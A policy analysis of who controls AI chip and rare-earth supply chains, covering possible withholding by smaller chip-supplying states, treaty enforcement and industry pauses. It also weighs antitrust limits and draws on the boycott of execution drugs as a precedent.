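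### How soon can others replace Chinese supply?

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which now runs Molycorp's old mine in California. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. This *price floor* protects the company if Chinese producers cut their prices, which they could do after a rival has built its plant. The US government has since arranged $1.6 billion for USA Rare Earth, which is developing a mine in Texas. In early 2026 Trump announced a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals for civilian industry, according to Industrial Info Resources.

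Three American companies, MP Materials, USA Rare Earth and Vulcan Elements, each plan magnet plants that could make 10,000 tonnes a year. China exported 5,649 tonnes of magnets in June 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الصين تواصل قطع إمدادات المعادن الأرضية عن اليابان*. At that pace, China would export more than twice as much in a year as the three companies could make at full capacity. China has also put MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its export control list, which could delay their projects and raise their costs, according to SMM's *China Hits Back*.

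Planned capacity outside China falls furthest short in the later stages of production. The IEA expects planned refineries outside China to handle about two thirds of the ore from planned mines by 2035, and planned magnet plants to handle only a third, according to OGN. Few suppliers make the necessary equipment. Holder reports in *IEA* that diversifying the whole chain would take about $60 billion over ten years.

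Forecasts of when all this will weaken China's position differ by many years.

| Source of forecast | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent | October 2025 | China's hold over the United States will last 12 to 24 months at most |
| Donald Trump | November 2026 | The United States will catch up with China within 10 months |
| Argus, a market analyst | 2026 | Projects involving Japan could ease shortages by 2027 or 2028 |
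| Semafor | May 2026 | No meaningful effect until well after Trump leaves office in January 2029 |
| IEA | 2026 | Announced magnet projects will meet well under 20% of demand outside China even in 2035 |

Bessent made this prediction to the Financial Times, as Euro2day's *Mπέσεντ* reports. The first 12 months have passed, and American officials are still complaining about shortages. Semafor's *View* gives a later date because of the time needed to open mines, build refineries and train engineers. Experience after 2010 supports the slower forecasts, since Japan still depends on China for most of its heavy rare earths 16 years later.

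From 1 January 2027, the Pentagon is supposed to stop buying weapons that contain certain Chinese minerals, except in narrow cases. But officials have privately told large contractors that they can still get waivers in urgent cases, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026). Suppliers had warned that without them they could not deliver missiles, ammunition and engines, including those needed for the war with Iran.

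Weapons use only a small part of the world's magnets, so a few subsidised plants could meet military needs years before carmakers can do without China. The Group of Seven industrial democracies has the broader goal of relying on no single country for more than 60% of its rare earths by 2030. Japan already gets about 60% of its rare-earth imports from China but is still short of yttrium and dysprosium.

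## Could the smaller chip-supplying countries withhold from the United States, or from everyone?

China has won concessions from Washington by withholding minerals. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control inputs that are at least as hard to replace. So far they have withheld them mainly from China, largely because Washington wanted them to. Several researchers and bloggers have asked whether these countries could withhold these inputs from the United States, or from everyone to stop AI development.

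### What the proposals want

Forethought, a research group, has published a plan for democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Forethought assumes that American companies will probably be the first to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person, and that other democracies will then lose most of their economic and military power. Under the plan, these countries keep supplying chips as long as the US government guarantees them the best American AI on the same commercial terms as US companies. If it refuses, they threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that the plan is far outside mainstream politics today.

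The United States might also break the bargain once it had superintelligence and no longer needed allied chips. Forethought proposes a "kill switch" that would let the allies destroy American data centres if they lost access to American AI. A government that won't guarantee that access seems even less likely to accept a kill switch. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj makes a milder proposal: allied countries should pool their chokepoints as leverage before they try to build leading AI models themselves, which would be far more expensive.

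The fear behind these plans has some basis. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks, according to Casteels's *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (2026).

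Other writers want to use the chip supply to stop AI development, rather than to share in it. A forum post, *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to*, argues that the European Union could do this by banning exports of ASML's EUV machines and Zeiss's optics. The post acknowledges that existing machines would keep running for a while. But the Dutch and German governments would have to make the decision, since EU members control their own exports, as CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes.

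A third set of proposals would use chip supply to enforce an international treaty. Only countries that joined could buy chips. These proposals differ most in whether the United States and China are members.

### What American officials feared from the Dutch

Nobody has tried such a threat against Washington, but in an essay Dylan looks for signs of Dutch leverage in the 2022–2024 talks about ASML's sales to China. Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments who took part in the talks, and coded their answers to questions such as whether the Dutch would have acted as soon without American pressure. Dylan chose ASML as a favourable case, because if even the only maker of EUV machines gives its government little leverage, weaker chokepoints probably give less.

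None of the former US officials interviewed named the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the foreign direct product rule. Several credited the Dutch with some influence, which they attributed partly to ASML, but also to a small team of expert officials and to Prime Minister Rutte's personal attention. One found it hard to imagine the Dutch winning a cycle of retaliation.

Dylan concludes that a smaller country has real leverage only under three conditions:

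1. The larger power cannot easily replace what the smaller country controls.
2. Losing it would hurt the larger power more than the smaller one.
3. The smaller country can withstand escalation for long enough.

ASML meets the first condition but probably not the other two. It depends on the United States for far more than the EUV light source and the Energy Department licence described earlier. Its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut, and a subsidiary in California makes the electron-beam tools that find defects in EUV patterns. Its machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software. ASML also could not rely on its home market instead. Casteels reports that less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe.

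Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, see more room for bargaining. They argue that Europe has leverage if the United States needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced machines out of China. Casteels replies that American markets and parts would be much harder for the Netherlands to replace than Dutch consent would be for the United States.

The interviews support only the narrow conclusion that owning a chokepoint did not by itself make Washington more cautious. The Dutch never threatened to cut off the United States, so the case can't show how American officials would have reacted to such a threat. Dylan does not say how many people took part, so it is hard to know how much "not one" means. The former US officials had reason to play down any fear of an ally, and the Biden administration valued alliances more than its successor seems to. The stakes were also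 modest, since the dispute was over ASML's sales to China. A Dutch government that had lost access to AI its hospitals and army relied on might accept greater risks. The study also provides little evidence about what several suppliers could do together.

### What a joint halt would stop, and when

Suppose the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all stopped their companies from supplying AI chips, high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking tools and servicing to anyone else.

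Finished chips would run short first. TSMC makes almost all leading AI processors, and no other company can do its kind of advanced packaging on a comparable scale (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Washington could order TSMC's Arizona factories to keep working, but they would still need memory and servicing from the four countries. Even Micron, the American memory producer, makes some of its memory in Japan and Taiwan.

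How long chipmakers elsewhere could keep going would depend on servicing. Some experts cited in ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* think China's most advanced tools would all stop working within a year without help from the toolmakers' engineers. IO+ reports a slower decline, with the share of usable chips falling within 12 to 18 months. Both estimates concern China's older DUV machines. EUV machines in American factories are more complex and might fail sooner, but many of the engineers who understand their light source live in California. Local stores of parts would also help for a while, since ASML's *Customer Support* explains that the company keeps spares close to its customers.

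A ban on new tools would take the longest to have an effect. Tom's Hardware's *Fire at ASML Could Disrupt EUV Fab Tool Supply* cites an older ASML estimate that a modern processor factory needs 9 to 18 EUV machines, so ASML's yearly output of about 70 would equip four to eight factories. Withholding those machines would not reduce anyone's current chip output, but it would prevent other countries from building replacements for TSMC.

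| Input withheld | When supply falls | When AI development slows | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Within weeks | Over the next few months, as new data centres stand empty | Evidence on TSMC's position; timing is inference |
| High-bandwidth memory | Once chipmakers use up their stocks | Little extra effect at first; blocks attempts to make AI chips elsewhere | Evidence on market shares; effect is inference |
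| Servicing | Over roughly 12 to 18 months | After a year or more | Expert opinion on China; inference for the United States |
| New tools | At once | After several years | Evidence on machine numbers; timing is inference |

Existing data centres would keep running, and most of them belong to American companies, so a halt would freeze the American lead in computing power. Epoch AI has found that leading developers don't use most of the world's AI computing power, so they could also rent or buy chips that others now use.

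Better algorithms would keep improving AI even if the stock of chips stopped growing. At the growth rates used earlier, effective computing power grows 15-fold a year without a halt and sixfold with one, so 12 months of progress would take about 18 months (log 15 / log 6 ≈ 1.5 years). Barnett cites estimates of efficiency growth ranging from threefold a year, which would make it 22 months, to sixtyfold, which would make it 15. The real slowdown could be larger, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Even so, a complete halt in chip supply seems likely to slow AI development rather than stop it.

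### How Washington and Beijing could answer

The United States could also stop the supply chain. Most of the AI chips that TSMC makes are American designs, and the four countries' own chipmakers use American software. Because the two sides supply successive stages of production, either can force the other's factories to close but can't easily run the chain alone.

Brookings expects Washington to resist even a much milder effort by these countries to reduce their dependence on American AI. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage members. It could also use Section 232, a US law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. Japan's main project to develop AI models for robots would be easy to target because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

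Washington may already be trying to prevent such coalitions. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American declaration on AI supply chains. According to Brookings, the draft says countries can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Those words could easily cover an alliance of chip suppliers. It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter.

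Nobody knows how far the United States would go in a serious conflict with its allies, so the harsher possibilities are inference. It could restrict their banks' access to dollars, cast doubt on its promises to defend Japan and South Korea, or stop selling weapons to Taiwan. Taiwan could cause the greatest shortage by acting alone, but it also depends most on American protection. Threatening to turn to China makes little sense for Taiwan, which China wants to absorb, and not much more for Japan, which is short of rare earths because of a dispute with Beijing about Taiwan.

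China's likely responses are easier to predict. It has already withheld heavy rare earths from Japan and basic car chips from Europe, and it could do both again. It could also close Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory factories in China or increase military pressure on Taiwan.

Either Taiwan or South Korea could stop most AI chip production on its own, so adding other countries to a coalition would do little to deepen the shortage. Members would mainly need each other for protection, so they would have to treat the punishment of one as the punishment of all. As in the volunteer's dilemma, each would prefer another country to withhold and take the punishment. In *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario, Washington forces the Dutch in 2028 to stop exporting older chipmaking machines to China, and other EU countries offer them little support.

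Brookings advises against using these supplies to apply pressure at all, because that would invite the confrontation that smaller countries want to avoid. It recommends that these countries instead buy and stockpile chips jointly, pool some of their AI research and keep openly available models as a fallback. These steps would help with Dylan's third condition by making the countries better able to withstand a cut-off, but they would not force Washington to do anything.

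### Three versions of the halt

A halt aimed only at the United States would leave the four countries with other customers. But American companies could still get chips, because they own data centres around the world and buyers elsewhere could rent or resell chips to them.

The threat to supply China instead is powerful in theory. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and 10% to China, a gap of 62% of the total. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year and every new chip goes to China, China closes that gap in log 1.62 / log 2.5 = 0.53 years, or just over six months. If China gets half the new chips and the United States gets none, it takes about 11 months. It would take longer in practice, because Washington would refuse to license American designs and China would have to build data centres for the chips. A threat to end the American lead this quickly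 would also probably make Washington treat the four countries as enemies before it made them an offer.

If the four withheld from both the United States and China, they would lose their largest customers and have no strong country to turn to. The aim would presumably be a worldwide pause, since neither power could end the embargo by offering to share its AI. China's own chips would be one of the few supplies still growing, though Huawei makes so few that China would gain on the United States only slowly. Washington would still object, and the coalition would also have to stop servicing Chinese factories.

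| Version | Aim | Who would retaliate | Main outside supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the United States | Access to American AI | The United States | Resale, rental, Intel | The four need American designs and protection |
| Against both powers | A worldwide pause | Both powers | Chinese chipmakers, Intel | No powerful ally |
| With both powers as members | A pause that others can't break | Countries outside the agreement | Existing chips, smuggling | The two powers have to agree first |

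In the first two versions, four smaller states try to make a stronger one change its policy, which embargoes have rarely achieved. In the third, the strongest states have already accepted the policy and keep chips from those that haven't. Withholding then only has to enforce the pause, which it can do by keeping countries outside the agreement from getting enough chips to break it, even if they concede nothing. The suppliers also keep selling to American and Chinese customers for permitted uses, so withholding costs them much less.

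### Enforcing a treaty through chip supply

The most detailed version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a halt led by the United States and China. It estimates that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else did.

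Under their draft, members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, somewhat less than leading developers used even for small models in 2025. They would monitor smaller runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Members would refuse chips and chipmaking tools to countries that stayed out, and could escalate to sanctions or sabotage against any that tried to build superintelligence.

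Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is closer to present policy. It would allow sales of advanced chips only to countries that meet safety standards set by a new international agency. Belfield thinks US allies would probably have to start without China. The agreement would then still have to withhold chips from a country that is a major AI developer and strong enough to retaliate. Belfield argues that stockpiles would help such a country only briefly, because chips go out of date within a few years at most.

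*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how many AI chips anyone can make. A "Chip Producers Alliance" would set national quotas, and governments would license each factory's output. One of the paper's models is OPEC, whose members often exceed their quotas. Chipmakers would be easier to control than oil producers. A few factories make nearly all the chips, and inspectors could check each batch of wafers. A company that cheated could also lose its lithography tools or design software, whereas OPEC has never been able to take away a member's drilling equipment. A cap would also raise chip prices, so the chipmakers might earn more by complying.

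Enforcement would still be imperfect. MIRI, whose researchers wrote the US–China proposal, cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that seek forbidden weapons. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. An AI programme needs more imported equipment than a few bombs do, but a single success outside the agreement could defeat the agreement's purpose.

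The hardest step is getting the United States and China to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that rivals do cooperate against a serious enough threat, as Chinese Nationalists and Communists did when they suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But Japan had already invaded China by then. Governments still disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be, and the United States and China could each suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down.

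If the two powers did agree, the smaller suppliers would instead have the important job of tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre and stopping production at any plant that inspectors could not check. Koopmanschap and Barten think this part is feasible today because there are so few factories.

### Why the time available is shrinking

Controls on new chips don't affect chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. Tracing a chip to a company doesn't reveal which building it is in.

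Barnett warns that the number of missing chips matters more than their share. If inspectors found 99% of 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would still be missing, twice Barnett's upper figure for the number of chips needed to train a leading model. The missing chips would take several years to wear out.

Efficiency gains make small hidden groups of chips more dangerous. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today. If the computing power required falls threefold a year, 10,000 would be enough after 25 months, or after seven months if it falls sixtyfold a year. Training would fit within the 16-chip limit after about eight years at the slower rate and just over two at the faster one. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes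 AI training more efficient, though such research would be far harder to police than a chip factory.

The four countries' control over new chips could weaken too. Barnett urges governments to keep chipmaking concentrated and to let advanced tools go only to countries likely to accept inspections, but governments are pushing for the opposite. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It also reports that some European officials fear Washington is pressing ASML to move more of its business to America. A prototype is a long way from reliable production, but if China or the United States builds its own complete supply chain, a halt by the smaller suppliers will no longer stop it from making chips.

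## Could companies that make, own or rent out AI chips withhold them together?

Companies could also withhold chips without a government telling them to, to raise the price or because they fear where AI is heading. Chip and memory makers could stop selling, cloud companies could stop renting, and AI developers could stop training models on the chips they own or lease. Each group would lose something different by refusing, and competition law is an obstacle for all three.

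### Chip and memory makers

Nvidia's data-centre business earned $107.6 billion in revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Selling to no one for a month would cost it about $36 billion. Withholding chips only from China would cost far less, since Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there, about 2% of the total.

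During a shortage, a company loses little revenue by refusing one customer, because another will buy the chips. When rules held up sales of the H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia switched the factory capacity to its newer Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a think-tank study of the shortage, also reports that TSMC had turned down requests for more capacity from both Nvidia and Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips. If Nvidia alone stopped ordering, Google would take the capacity. A pact among chip designers would therefore need TSMC to leave the freed capacity idle.

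Memory makers are harder to replace. A new plant costs $15–20 billion, according to SlashGear's *Two Companies Make Most Of The Memory Chips Inside Of Our Devices* (2026), and takes years to build. If two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stopped selling, the third could barely raise its output, but it could charge an enormous price.

Chipmakers have already kept supply tight without any proven agreement. CNAS found that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they feared demand would collapse after they built new factories. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said demand was about three times what the company could produce. This caution about investing restricts supply as a cartel would, but nobody can use it to target a particular buyer, and the companies are now investing more.

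### Cloud companies

An unused hour of computing power can't be sold later, unlike oil left in the ground. In late November 2026, Nvidia's B300 chip rented for $7.19 an hour, or about $63,000 a year if rented continuously. A company that kept 100,000 of them off the market for a year would give up $6.3 billion in rent.

Between January and October, rents rose by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the older H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. But The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that the B300's price fell 7% in the weeks after October. Asian data centres that were counting on Chinese customers had been hit by new US limits on exporting advanced AI chips to the region, and were offering their spare capacity to Americans. Some rents on multi-year contracts fell by 30–40%, according to an industry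 executive cited in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*.

The new limits probably explain only part of the fall in prices, because B300 prices had started to slip in October. Most contracts are also private, so published prices cover a small part of the market. But the fall is consistent with the earlier finding that cutting supply to one buyer leaves more for everybody else.

Smaller cloud companies that borrowed heavily to buy chips would gain most from breaking a joint refusal, since they need the rent to repay their lenders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could hold out longer, and could use the idle chips for their own AI. Any refusal by them would therefore look suspicious, because it would deprive competing AI developers of computing power.

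### AI developers

A developer that pauses training can keep selling its existing models, so the main disadvantage is falling behind rivals. Revenue in this market can change quickly. CNAS reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Anthropic's offer instead fits an assurance problem, in which a company prefers to cooperate as long as it can trust the others to do so. Other developers may not share that preference. An open letter in 2023 asked all of them to pause for six months, and none did.

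More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a statement asking the US government to support international coordination, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement does not itself call for a pause.

A pause would also leave developers with idle chips that they could rent to anyone still training AI models. Brokers say that some AI startups are already trying to pass on servers they no longer need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. Unless a pause also covered rentals, it could move computing power from the developers that joined to those that refused.

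### When is a joint refusal illegal?

In the United States, a company acting alone can usually choose its customers, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal *per se*, meaning that they accept no justification. They often treat joint refusals to sell the same way, especially if the companies dominate the market.

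A good cause does not make such a boycott legal. In 1983 a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., stopped accepting court appointments to defend poor people until the city raised their fees. The boycott badly disrupted the criminal courts, and the city gave in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then took action against the lawyers, who argued that they were trying to change public policy and that better pay would mean better defence for the poor. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal per se.

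The lawyers had relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In that case, Black residents of a Mississippi county had refused to shop at white-owned stores to demand equal treatment, and the Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech protected their peaceful boycott. The Court distinguished the lawyers' case because they wanted an economic advantage for themselves, whereas the residents had wanted political change.

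Chipmakers that stopped selling to make AI safer would fall somewhere between the two. They might sincerely not be doing it for money, but they are competitors, and a shortage would raise the price of anything they still sold. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites another discouraging case, in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered public safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies that lost such a case could owe their customers three times the damage. Chipmakers can, however, lobby together for a law that would force them all to stop selling.

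European law leaves more room for a good reason. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions:

- They improve production, distribution or technical progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions go no further than necessary.
- Substantial competition remains.

In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop making their least efficient models. A pause on one dangerous kind of AI model might qualify on similar grounds, but a refusal to sell any advanced chips probably would not, because buyers would have no alternative.

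### The memory makers' record

The DRAM cartel of 1998–2002 is the best evidence that a few chip companies can secretly restrict a market for years. It also shows how leniency for the first member to confess gives each member reason to fear that another will confess first. In the United States, a leniency programme spared Micron prosecution, while even Elpida, a smaller Japanese maker, paid $84 million.

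Later accusations have been harder to prove. Courts have twice refused to infer an agreement from memory makers cutting production at about the same time, according to *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026). A class action filed in June 2026 accuses Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of creating a shortage of ordinary DRAM by moving production to HBM. In November a judge allowed it to proceed and compared the companies to "hawks flying in formation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*.

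MegaObzor's *На Samsung, SK Hynix и Micron подали в суд* reports that the judge pointed to new facts, such as Micron's closure of its consumer business, and refused to ignore the earlier cartel. The ruling means only that the claim is plausible. An innocent explanation is that each company could earn more from HBM, which uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM.

A joint refusal on moral grounds would be much easier to prosecute, because the companies would probably announce it and so supply the proof of agreement that the memory-chip plaintiffs have struggled to find.

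### Coordinated pauses

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett try to design a pause that AI developers could adopt without breaking the law. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause similar work too. They would all resume only after an investigation was complete and the models met a safety threshold.

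The proposal comes in four versions. The legal risks in the table are Felstead's assessment of American law.

| Version | Who makes developers pause | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Low | Developers can ignore it |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, through a contract | High, possibly illegal per se | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
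| Mutual auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Lower, but still real | Courts may see one joint restraint |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Very low | Legislation takes time |

Alaga and Schuett favour the auditor in the near term and a legal requirement eventually. To reduce the risk, they suggest that developers make their commitments independently, let the auditor pass on news of failed tests, keep commercial secrets to themselves, and avoid retaliating against companies that stay out.

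These precautions weaken the pause. Felstead points out that firm commitments, verification and penalties make a pause effective but also help to prove that competitors made an agreement. Without retaliation, the group also has few ways to pressure a developer that refuses to join. Cloud companies could help by cutting off computing power during a pause, as Alaga and Schuett suggest, but a joint promise to do so would carry its own legal risks.

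A leading developer might also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, or a trailing developer might do so to catch up. Competition authorities have good reason to worry about this, which is an argument for an independent auditor and against a blanket exemption.

Developers could ask the authorities for approval first, but this often takes months, according to Just Security. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. A Senate bill introduced in July 2026 addresses sharing information about AI risks, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Sharing information is a much smaller step than stopping work together.

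### What governments can order

A government could try to overrule a refusal to supply chips. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before others. Congress has to renew this power periodically. It would be most useful against American companies such as Nvidia and Micron, and could not directly force factories in Taiwan or South Korea to produce chips.

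The same act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. A president who wanted a pause might be able to use this provision, though nobody has tested whether it would cover one.

The US government can also forbid supply. Export controls in June 2026 made Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls quickly achieved a kind of withholding that competitors could not safely have agreed on. But the government targeted one company's models, and Anthropic had no choice, so the episode is poor evidence of whether companies would withhold supply together.

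### Drug makers and American executions

The nearest precedent for companies withholding a product on moral grounds is drug companies' refusal to supply drugs for executions in the United States. Most states with the death penalty use lethal injection, and until 2010 they usually began the injection with the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Hospira, its only American manufacturer, stopped production that year. It planned to resume in Italy but gave up when the authorities there demanded a guarantee that prisons would never get the drug.

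Some states then bought thiopental through a company in London until the British government stopped the exports, according to Marris's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*. Others switched to pentobarbital, whose Danish maker, Lundbeck, tried to block sales to prisons. In December 2011 the European Union required exporters of such drugs to give assurances that nobody would use them for executions, according to CHEManager's *EU Puts Squeeze On Drug Supplies For U.S. Executions* (2011). In 2016 Pfizer also refused to supply drugs for executions. It had been the last federally approved manufacturer whose drugs were still available for that use, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

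The drug companies could each refuse separately, without forming a cartel, which kept them clear of competition law. Refusing also cost them almost nothing because prisons bought so little. Not all of them acted purely on principle. The German company Fresenius Kabi supplied 90% of the propofol, a common anaesthetic, used in American hospitals. In 2012 it stopped distributors from selling the drug to prisons because it feared that an execution using it would lead the EU to restrict all its exports to the United States, according to Scientific American.

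States found substitutes. Texas has bought pentobarbital from pharmacies that mix drugs to order, and state law keeps the pharmacies' names secret. Other states turned to different sedatives, nitrogen gas or the firing squad. Louisiana carried out no executions for 15 years, partly because it could not get the drugs, then resumed in 2025 with nitrogen, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*. Ohio, however, has not executed anyone since 2018.

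| Year | Executions in the United States |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 46 |
| 2016 | 20 |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2024 | 25 |
| 2025 | 47 |
| 2026, to 19 November | 39 |

All 39 executions in 2026 were by lethal injection, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution List 2026* (2026). Florida carried out 20 of them, each beginning with the sedative etomidate. Twelve others used pentobarbital, and seven began with midazolam.

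The refusal passed the first test of success fairly well, because the large manufacturers have kept to it for years. It only partly passed the second, because states lost thiopental completely but can still get pentobarbital. An execution needs so little of the drug that one willing pharmacist can supply a state, whereas training a leading AI model takes far too many chips for one small, secret seller to supply.

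On the third test, the refusal clearly delayed executions in some states. The national figures are weaker evidence, because executions had already fallen by more than half between 1999 and 2010, and the pandemic interrupted them in 2020 and 2021. The later rise also had political causes. Dallas (2026), in *There was a surge in executions in 2025*, attributes it partly to the Trump administration's support for the death penalty and to Florida, where executions rose from one in 2024 to 19 in 2025.

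The result of the fourth test depends on whose aim counts. Most manufacturers wanted to keep their own products out of executions, and they largely succeeded at little cost. The European Union also wanted to help end the death penalty, but in 2025 the United States executed more people than in any year since 2009.
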